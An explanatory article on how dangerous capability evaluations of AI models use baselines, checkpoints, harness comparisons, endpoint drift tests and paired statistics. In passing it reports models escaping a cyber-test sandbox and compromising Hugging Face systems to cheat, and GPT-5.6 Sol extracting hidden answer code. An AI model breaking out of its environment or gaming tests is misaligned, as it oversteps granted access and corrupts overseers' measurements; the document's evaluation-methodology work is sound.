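# Baselines and reference states in dangerous capability evaluations of AI models

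## What a baseline tells an evaluator

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has abilities that could contribute to severe harm, even if it would not use them unprompted. Evaluators ask the model to break into a practice computer network, for example, or to troubleshoot a virology experiment, and record how often it succeeds. The score shows what one model can do now, but not whether it could do the same thing a month earlier or, if it could not, what changed. To find that out, the evaluator needs a reference state, which is a fixed model or some other fixed condition to compare the tested model with. The baseline is the reference state's score on the same test.

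Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed such tests for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and the ability to spread beyond the developer's control. Developers now tend to concentrate on fewer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that its members' assessments typically cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and autonomous AI research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science as not fully mature, even though frontier models already surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols.

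### How a model is made

Today's leading models are neural networks, large sets of numerical weights that a training algorithm adjusts to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data through the network, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has been pre-trained but not fine-tuned. It has broad knowledge but mostly continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions.

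Fine-tuning prepares the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. The rewards may come from people's judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks the answer. Safety training uses the same methods to make the model refuse certain requests. The developer then connects the model to tools such as web search and to software that helps it plan and act over many steps. The developer may also let the model use more computing power for intermediate reasoning before answering.

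A dangerous ability can enter at any of these points. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from the later ones, fine-tuning and extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. An evaluator who tests only the finished product measures the combined effect of everything the developer did. To separate the effects of each stage, the developer has to keep checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training), and the evaluator has to test more than one.

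Testing also takes elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, repeated attempts or light training to make a model show the most it can do. A safety-trained model may score zero on a test of weapons knowledge only because it refuses to answer. The Frontier Model Forum considers it good practice to maintain test versions that refuse less often, since even people with few resources can get past refusals with clever prompts or basic fine-tuning. If evaluators elicit one checkpoint well and another badly, part of the difference in scores comes from the elicitation. This problem is most likely with base models and other early checkpoints, because a benchmark may reveal little about a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions.

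### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They model capability with a standard formula from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model succeeds half the time when its capability equals the difficulty, and its chance of success always rises with capability.

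With a propensity, both too little and too much can cause failure. One of their illustrations is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth $15 on average and is the best of the three. A model that is too averse to risk takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. The formula accordingly has two limits, b₁ and b₂, with an ideal band between them:

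P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

θ is now the strength of the propensity, and A scales the curve so that its peak reaches 1. If the upper limit moves off to infinity, so that too much is never a problem, the capability formula returns as a special case.

An evaluator can call an increase in capability from one checkpoint to a later one a gain, but to interpret a change in propensity, the evaluator must also know on which side of the band each checkpoint lay. A measurement of capability also cannot replace a measurement of propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' safety scores with their ratings on LMArena, a public ranking of general language ability, and found a correlation of only about 0.10.

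Carter Musheno's 2026 primer for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, points out that a model can be dangerous while doing exactly what its user intends, such as helping a criminal. Dangerous capability and misbehavior can also occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain information that helped them cheat. A capability evaluation could have shown that the models were able to do this, but whether they would do it unasked is a question of propensity.

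### Absolute questions and questions of change

An evaluator can use a capability score to judge whether a model is above a danger threshold or whether it has gained an ability it previously lacked.

Much safety policy is based on what a model can do in absolute terms. Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. This rule does not consider the model's past. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), signatory companies normally define risk tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

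These thresholds still need a reference point, which is often human performance. The Frontier Model Forum describes PhD-level expertise in fields such as virology as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. By this standard, if a novice using the model performs well below that level on key technical tasks, the developer can take this as evidence that a barrier to harm remains. An absolute question may therefore also involve a comparison, but with people rather than with an earlier version of the model.

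The same result can be enough to show that a model has a capability but nearly useless for showing that the model has improved. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a minimum threshold for autonomous cyber attack and states it on a lower confidence bound, roughly the lowest success rate that the results make plausible, so that one lucky run does not determine whether a model meets it. The evidence includes two results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which completed a full simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts in an April 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute and in 6 of 10 in a more recent evaluation. Either result shows that the model can complete the attack. To attribute the rise to an improvement in the model, an evaluator would have to know that the tasks, tools and limits stayed the same. Even then, with only ten attempts in each evaluation, chance alone could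 easily produce a gap of three.

### An example: 34 tasks out of 100

Suppose a model solves 34 of 100 cyber tasks after a training run, and its developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 20. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the model's true success rate probably lies between about 25 and 44 percent. Even the low end is above the developer's threshold, so the developer should add the safeguards, whatever the model scored before the run.

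Now suppose that the checkpoint from before the run solved 33 tasks in the same harness, meaning the same prompts, tools, limits and grader. The evaluator has detected no gain, but this doesn't establish that there was none, because the real change could be several tasks even if the measured difference is one. The totals also don't show whether both checkpoints solve the same tasks, since the model may have learned to solve five and lost the ability to solve four. The baseline does show that the model was probably over the threshold before the run began. If the developer has been handling or selling the earlier checkpoint under lighter rules, that checkpoint is the more urgent problem.

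If the baseline is instead 8 tasks, the gain of 26 is nearly five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it is unlikely to be due to luck. The developer can conclude that the later checkpoint performs much better on this test and that its measured score crossed the threshold during the run. The developer can't yet conclude that the run taught the model a wholly new skill, because the earlier checkpoint solved 8 tasks and might have solved many more under pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If the run combined new data with reinforcement learning, the developer also can't attribute the gain to either one until someone tests them separately.

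If nobody tested the earlier checkpoint, the score of 34 still triggers the safeguards, but it cannot show whether the model's ability has changed. The developer would lack the evidence to announce a new ability or to assure the public that nothing had changed. It could get that evidence only by finding the old checkpoint and testing it now.

### When an earlier state of the same model is necessary

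Some dangerous capability evaluations don't require a fixed earlier state of the same model. A developer that finds its model above a danger threshold should act without waiting for a baseline.

An evaluator needs to compare a model with an earlier state to call an ability new, because testing the model at one moment cannot show that it lacked the ability before. The evaluator also needs this comparison to trace the ability to a step in the model's development. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers who get a worrying result to study why the capability emerged and to adjust the architecture, the data or the training tasks. To do this efficiently, a developer must know which of these to adjust, and it learns this by comparing the model with a state that differs from it in as few respects as possible.

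A baseline also helps an evaluator find out which earlier safety findings are out of date. Measure 7.6 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires a company to update its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, for example because further fine-tuning, additional tools or more computing power at the time of use have materially changed the model. Suppose a company judged a model acceptable in March because it solved only 8 cyber tasks. The company cannot rely on that judgement for a version that solves 34, but the judgement may well still hold for one that solves 9. The company can tell these cases apart only if it has kept a record of the March score and the test conditions. Measure 7.3 requires companies to report how scores compare across versions of a model.

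If an absolute test is cheap and automated, a developer can rerun it on every version of a model without relying on earlier results. But the most realistic assessments put people through a simulated attack scenario with and without the model, and the Frontier Model Forum considers them so expensive that they may not be feasible for every model. In practice, developers carry some findings forward from one checkpoint to the next, and they need a cheaper test, run on both checkpoints, to justify doing so. Some developers are exploring automated checks for this purpose. The Forum does not yet regard these techniques as reliable, and says that developers estimate conservatively how much capabilities might have changed between checkpoints.

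### The choice of reference state

An earlier checkpoint is one of several reference states, and an evaluator should choose among them according to the question at hand.

| Reference state | Question it answers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint of the same model | Did the ability grow between these two moments of training? | The cause, if more than one thing changed in between |
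| Base model | Was the ability there before fine-tuning? | Whether a low score reflects missing ability or poor elicitation |
| Twin model, trained identically except for one intervention | Did this intervention produce the ability? | Whether it would have the same effect in a larger or different model |
| Previous generation from the same developer | Can the new model do what the last one could not? | The cause, since size, data and fine-tuning usually all differ |
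| Trend line across earlier models | Is the ability greater than the growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data) would predict? | Whether the predicted level is itself safe |
| Another developer's model | Does the new model exceed what is already available elsewhere? | How the ability arose, and whether the other model is safe |
| World without AI | How much more can people do with the model than with the tools they already have? | Whether earlier models already gave the same help |

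Some of these comparisons can also help to settle an absolute question. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer may accept a new model because it scores consistently below one already judged safe to release without safeguards. This inference is reasonable if the tests track the danger and the original judgement was sound. It is weaker when the new model scores slightly higher and the developer accepts it because the danger threshold still seems distant. Small increases accepted over several generations can add up to a large one. Many developers guard against this by deciding in advance how much performance can increase, or how much time can pass, before they carry out a fuller assessment.

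A comparison with other developers' models has a similar weakness. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model with human experts and with open models, which anyone can download. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the new model performed about as well as the experts, who scored 22%, and below the strongest open model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored 40.7%. This is fair evidence that releasing the new model would add little to the virology knowledge the public could already obtain, but weak evidence that the model is harmless, because gpt-oss-120b itself scored nearly twice as high as the experts.

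## Keeping the earlier model and the test unchanged

A baseline recorded in March is useful for a test in October only if nothing but the model has changed. This gets harder to guarantee over time, because evaluators replace faulty tasks, developers withdraw old models, and software changes. An evaluator who may need to repeat a comparison therefore has to keep the earlier model and a full record of the test.

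### What to store

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the earlier model | Nobody can run the model on a new or corrected test |
| Decoding settings, such as the randomness of the output and the amount of reasoning | Extra thinking time looks like extra ability |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request | The model may refuse a task or skip its reasoning for reasons unrelated to its ability |
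| Tools | A better search engine or code interpreter looks like a better model |
| Limits on time, attempts and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) | A task that the earlier model had no time to finish looks like one it could not do |
| Task version | Easier, harder or corrected tasks change the score of an unchanged model |
| Grader | A stricter or looser rule for success has the same effect |
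| Raw transcripts | Nobody can grade the old attempts again or check them for refusals and cheating |

Weights and transcripts are the hardest items to replace. An evaluator can use the transcripts to apply a new grading rule to old attempts, but they don't show how the old model would have handled a new task. The weights allow new attempts, though reproducing the old score also requires the original settings, tools and limits.

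Some organisations already publish much of what is on this list. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, writes a configuration file for each model with its name, reasoning level and token limits. It also publishes its harness code and, for its newest benchmark, replays of each run. It doesn't have the weights of commercial models, which it accesses through their developers' servers.

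*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure used by METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. METR first tries a new model on a small development set and chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, has people review any suspicious runs, and publishes the raw data with a dated log of corrections. The procedure stays constant, but the scaffold can vary between models. This makes sense if the aim is to bring out each model's full ability, but part of a rise in the score may come from a better scaffold.

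### Separating the model from the harness

Suppose a new model solves 45% of a set of cyber tasks in a new harness, and the old model solved 20% in the old harness. The score has risen by 25 points, but the evaluator can't tell how much of this comes from the model. To find out, the evaluator also runs the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old one:

| | Old harness | New harness |
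|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 32% |
| New model | 27% | 45% |

Write S(m, h) for the score of model m in harness h. In the old harness, the new model's advantage is S(new, old) − S(old, old) = 27 − 20 = 7 points. In the new harness it is S(new, new) − S(old, new) = 45 − 32 = 13 points. The difference between the two advantages is the interaction:

I = [S(new, new) − S(old, new)] − [S(new, old) − S(old, old)] = 13 − 7 = 6

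The interaction is the extra gain that appears only when the new model and the new harness are used together. It might arise because the new model is better at using a tool that the new harness provides. The old model gains 12 points from the new harness, so the total gain of 25 points splits into 7 + 12 + 6.

The arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide the last 6 points between the model and the harness. Splitting them equally, which gives the model 10 points and the harness 15, is only a convention. Reporting both advantages is more informative, since the improvement is 7 points for someone who keeps the old tools and 13 points for someone who has the new ones.

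The interaction also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as proportions. The new model solves 35% more tasks than the old one in the old harness and 41% more in the new harness, so its proportional gains are similar. A model that raises every success rate by the same proportion will show an interaction in percentage points even if it isn't especially suited to the new tools.

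The old model's score in the new harness also matters for safety. If the developer's danger threshold is 30%, the old model crossed it when the new harness appeared, without further training. By then the developer may already have sold access to that model or published its weights.

### When the tasks and the software change

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which changed both the tasks and the software. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also moved from METR's own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model had not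 changed.

METR had also run Opus 4.5 on the old tasks in the new software, which gave 270 minutes. Moving to Inspect therefore lowered the estimate by 19 minutes, and the new tasks then raised it by 50. For OpenAI's o3 model, METR filled in all four cells:

| o3's time horizon | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

Moving to Inspect lowered o3's time horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones, an interaction of 19 minutes. The confidence intervals are much wider than these differences, so the table is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of the size of any effect. But METR also compared the two systems task by task and found that o3 and the older GPT-4o scored significantly higher in Vivaria on the old tasks. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold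 elicited slightly stronger performance from both models.

The change altered the models' horizons by different proportions, so it also altered comparisons between them. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. GPT-5's horizon is about 16 times GPT-4's on the old test and 59 times on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's new result with GPT-4's old one would give a ratio of 25, which is not correct for either test.

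The remedy is to rerun the old models on the new test. This is slow, since METR needs at least one to two weeks for a typical evaluation, and it is not always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed major scaffold changes, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. An evaluator who can't rerun everything can at least compare a few old models' scores on both tests to check whether the revision changed the scale.

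### When the analysis and the scoring change

A result can also move without any new attempts. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability formula above. Until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its 50% point lies near the longest tasks in the data, and a shallower curve moves that point to a longer time. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting the mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of earlier models. The January figures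 above predate the correction. METR had kept the result of each attempt, so it could correct the horizons of old and new models without running them again.

In the same analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours but sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. When METR changed its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve, the horizon fell to 9 hours, because the new curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. If two checkpoints differed only in this way, the more capable one would get the lower score. Evaluators should therefore compare success rates on individual tasks as well as the summary figure.

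Grading rules can have a much larger effect. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
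| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating. Counting it as success credits a skill the task wasn't meant to test. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, so the 71-hour estimate has an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. An evaluator who wants to compare Sol with an earlier model must at least treat cheating the same way for both. This requires the earlier model's transcripts, because a table of passes and failures doesn't show which passes involved cheating.

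### Two harnesses for one puzzle benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. The games show unusually clearly how much a harness can matter, though they aren't a dangerous capability evaluation.

GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed much of the difficulty to the harness. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. OpenAI ran the model in its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

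The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that its official scores use one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results with and without such settings. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's next model, Astra, scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves reasoning and condenses long records. Raising the reasoning setting from low to maximum increased Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. An evaluator therefore needs a record of both the harness and the reasoning level to interpret a later score.

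Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this mistake, and says the proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both in the Standard harness. Of the apparent 92.1-point gain, 54.9 points come from changing the model and 37.2 from then giving Astra the Provider Adapter. Calculating the interaction between model and harness would also require Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same private games. OpenAI's 38.3% is not a substitute, because OpenAI obtained it on the public games with its own version of the harness.

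Which of the two harnesses is better depends on the question. To judge whether a model is safe in absolute terms, the evaluator should use the harness that brings out the most ability, since an attacker can use the same settings. When the question is how much ability has changed, running both models in the same harness ensures that the difference in scores doesn't come from a difference in harness. But a common harness will understate the gain if new models increasingly rely on features it lacks, so the evaluator should run both models in both harnesses.

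### Hosted models that change behind one name

Outside evaluators usually access a commercial model by sending requests to an online address, called an endpoint. The provider can change the model at that address without changing its name.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test, in the paper's revised version, was to say whether a number was prime, and it used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" about 99% of the time. The prompt told the models to reason step by step, but that version mostly gave only an answer, and GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

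The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the study had found a change in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. Fine-tuning can suppress an ability or bring it out, so a worse answer to one prompt doesn't show that the ability has gone. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When the critics added 500 composites, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", and concluded that neither could really tell primes from composites.

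The revised study partly answers this criticism. A model that always guessed "prime" would score about 50% on a balanced set, well below the March version's 84.0%. The disagreement probably arose because the critics excluded composites with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, most of which have a small factor that is easy to find. The March version may have recognised easy composites and failed on hard ones. But the critics' main objection still holds, because nobody can infer from the June score what that version would do with a better prompt. A fall from 84% to 51% on a weapons test would therefore not have justified removing any safeguards.

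Chen and colleagues could at least compare two dated versions, because OpenAI offered both at the same time. When a model's name has no date, the evaluator may not know that the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

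### Testing whether an endpoint still serves the same model

An evaluator who suspects a change can treat it as a statistical question. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from an endpoint and from a reference copy of the model, and tested whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Their best tests use the maximum mean discrepancy. With k(x, y) as a measure of how similar two answers are, its square is

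MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are two answers from the reference copy, y and y′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over many answers. If the two sources are the same, answers resemble each other as much across the sources as within them, and the result is zero. With about ten answers per prompt, one such test had a median chance of 77.4% of detecting a real alteration. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the method to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

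Even an unchanged model may give different answers because of random sampling or the provider's hardware, so the evaluator first has to measure how often its answers differ when the test is repeated. In the ChatGPT study this rate was 2.8% for one model and 7.0% for the other. *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrates its test on a range of legitimate ways to serve a model. All 26 endpoints that served the stated model passed, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect a provider that diverted 10% of traffic to another model.

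These audits look for substitution, where a provider swaps one model for another. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that an evaluator also needs to detect changes to a model whose name stays the same, which a test designed to tell one company's model from another's will typically miss. One approach is continuous monitoring. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months, comparing the probabilities that each model assigned to its next token. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. The changes are unconfirmed because the study had no independent record of what the providers had done.

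An outsider has no reference copy of a closed model and must compare the endpoint's current answers with answers saved earlier. Even a clearly detected change doesn't show that a dangerous ability has grown. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes of a change, including further fine-tuning, a new system prompt and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money). Conversely, a test on ordinary prompts may miss fine-tuning that affects only a narrow skill. In practice, evaluators can use such tests to decide when to repeat the dangerous capability evaluation.

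### Retired models and preserved weights

An evaluator can re-run an old model only if someone has kept it. In 2023, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, OpenAI maintained its dated snapshots for only a few months. METR has results for an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview on its new tasks only because it ran both models, in the old software, before OpenAI retired them.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This allows later comparisons with those models, but it doesn't give outsiders access to them. The commitment also doesn't cover every intermediate checkpoint, so a developer has to save those separately, along with the software needed to run them.

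Models with public weights are more dependable references because anyone can store a copy and run it in a future harness. An evaluator can include one in every round of testing, and a change in the model's score means that the test has changed.

### The snapshot tested and the model released

A thorough evaluation takes weeks, and developers often continue fine-tuning in the meantime, so the version they release may differ from the one the evaluators tested. The automated checks that the Frontier Model Forum judged unreliable in April 2025 would measure later snapshots to confirm that they had stayed within set bounds. The Forum gives no specific reason for its judgment, but its discussion of benchmarks suggests one. A new skill, such as operating a computer, can change what a model makes possible even if the model scores lower on traditional benchmarks. A check that tracks only those benchmarks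 would then pass a model that had become more dangerous.

Testing the final version avoids this problem. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as a "railfree" version, so METR could test the finished model without estimating the effect of later training. An evaluator with only an earlier version can label the result accordingly, as METR does with the entry "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" in its time-horizon data.

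Published scores don't always come with such labels. TNW reports that critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing results for an internal build of Llama 4 instead of the public one. It also reports that figures in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed after publication. The older Sol model's score on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, a figure that came from a reasoning level OpenAI does not sell. This more than doubled the baseline and so reduced Astra's apparent gain. OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the original figure. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI regards late changes as routine, since the checkpoint, harness and grading may all still be changing in the hours before a launch. Chen suggests that companies should have to state what changed whenever they revise a score.

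## Telling a real change from noise

A checkpoint will rarely get the same score twice, even with the same tasks, tools and grader, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Before treating a difference between two states as a real change, an evaluator has to estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce.

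### Where the variation comes from

Evaluation scores can vary by chance because of the model's answers, the choice of tasks, the grader and the training run. Testing the same checkpoint repeatedly averages out the randomness in its answers, but removes little or none of the variation from the other three sources.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates luck in the answers from the choice of tasks. The score for one attempt at task i is xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's average over many attempts at that task and εᵢ is the luck of this attempt. If the model makes K attempts at each of n tasks, the variance of its overall score (the square of the standard error) is

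Var(score) = [Var(x) + σ²/K] / n

Var(x) measures how much the model's success rate varies from task to task, and σ² is the average variance of a single attempt. More attempts per task shrink only σ²/K. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, making two attempts per task instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and making four cuts it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds, so reducing it further requires more tasks.

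Miller advises against trying to remove luck by setting the model's sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. At that setting, a question that the model would otherwise get right 60% of the time becomes a certain success, and one that it would get right 40% of the time becomes a certain failure. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance between questions, which repeated testing can't reduce.

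How much the choice of tasks matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. The choice of tasks adds no error to an estimate of benchmark accuracy, so enough repeated attempts will show whether two models differ on the benchmark. It does add error to an estimate of generalized accuracy, so a significant difference on the benchmark may not be significant for questions of that kind in general. Dangerous capability evaluators usually need generalized accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the targets in the evaluation.

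An evaluator can also use the report's statistical models (generalized linear mixed models) to decide whether to add tasks or attempts. NIST's summary compares two sets of reasoning questions, one about reading simple tables and one about judging logical arguments, on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. The models' answers to any one question were more consistent on the table set, but their performance varied more from question to question. Extra attempts would therefore help less on the table set than on the logic set.

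Repeating an evaluation averages out a grader's random errors, but not its systematic ones. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of failed attempts and rejects 10% of successful ones. A model with no ability will score 5%, and a true gain of 10 points will look like 8.5. Worse, the grader's error rates may differ between the two states, for example if the newer checkpoint writes more convincing wrong answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), joint guidance from government AI institutes, recommends checking an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample. For a comparison between two states, that sample should include answers from both.

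Finally, training is partly random. The random seed determines details such as the network's initial weights and the order of the training data, and some abilities appear only with some seeds. Repeated tests of one checkpoint can't measure this variation, because they all use the same trained weights. That doesn't matter for judging whether this checkpoint is more capable than an earlier one, but a developer that wants to know whether its training method reliably produces an ability has to train the model more than once.

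### Comparing task by task

Suppose an evaluator gives an old and a new state the same 200 tasks. The old state solves 30 and the new one 44:

| | New state solves | New state fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old state solves | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Old state fails | 22 | 148 | 170 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The gain is 14 tasks, or 7 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

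SE(unpaired) = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[(0.15 × 0.85 + 0.22 × 0.78)/200] ≈ 3.9 points

Dividing the gain by its standard error gives z ≈ 1.8. The corresponding p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed, is about 0.07. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to z above 1.96, so this gain is not significant.

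But the samples aren't independent, since both states attempted the same tasks. Of the 200 tasks, 170 had the same result both times and say nothing about which state is better. The evidence is in the 22 tasks gained and the 8 lost. With g for gains and l for losses, the paired standard error is

SE(paired) = √{[(g + l)/n − ((g − l)/n)²]/n} = √[(0.15 − 0.0049)/200] ≈ 2.7 points

Now z ≈ 2.6 and p is about 0.01. As a check that avoids these approximations, the evaluator can ask how often 30 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 8. The answer is about 1.6% of the time, which is still significant. If each state made several attempts per task, the evaluator would calculate the difference in success rates dᵢ for each task and use the general form:

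SE(paired) = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

where d̄ is the average difference. Pairing helps because the tasks that are hard for one state tend to be hard for the other. In terms of the correlation r between the two states' results,

SE(paired)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂

In the example r is about 0.5. Scores from checkpoints of the same model will often correlate at least this strongly, so pairing should be especially useful for comparing them. Miller calls the improvement "free" because it requires no further testing. But it does require results for each task, so if a company publishes only its totals, outsiders can do only the unpaired calculation.

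Pairing doesn't always change which differences are statistically significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 exam questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a typical difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but five of the 15 differences between models were significant with or without it.

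### When tasks are related

The formulas above assume that the tasks are independent of one another. Many test sets violate this assumption. A cyber test may include five tasks on the same piece of software, and a model that has learned how that software works may gain all five together. The evaluator then has fewer independent pieces of evidence than tasks. Treating each group of related tasks as a cluster corrects for this:

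SE(clustered) = (1/n) · √{Σ over clusters of [Σ over tasks in the cluster of (dᵢ − d̄)]²}

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If deviations on related tasks tend to have the same sign, their sum is larger and the standard error grows. Otherwise, the standard error is close to the ordinary paired one.

If the tasks fall into equal clusters of m, the standard error grows by a factor of about √[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between the changes on two tasks in the same cluster. Suppose the 200 tasks cover 40 pieces of software, with five tasks for each and a correlation of 0.3. The factor is then about 1.5. The standard error rises from 2.7 points to 4.0 and z falls from 2.6 to about 1.75, so the same gain is no longer significant.

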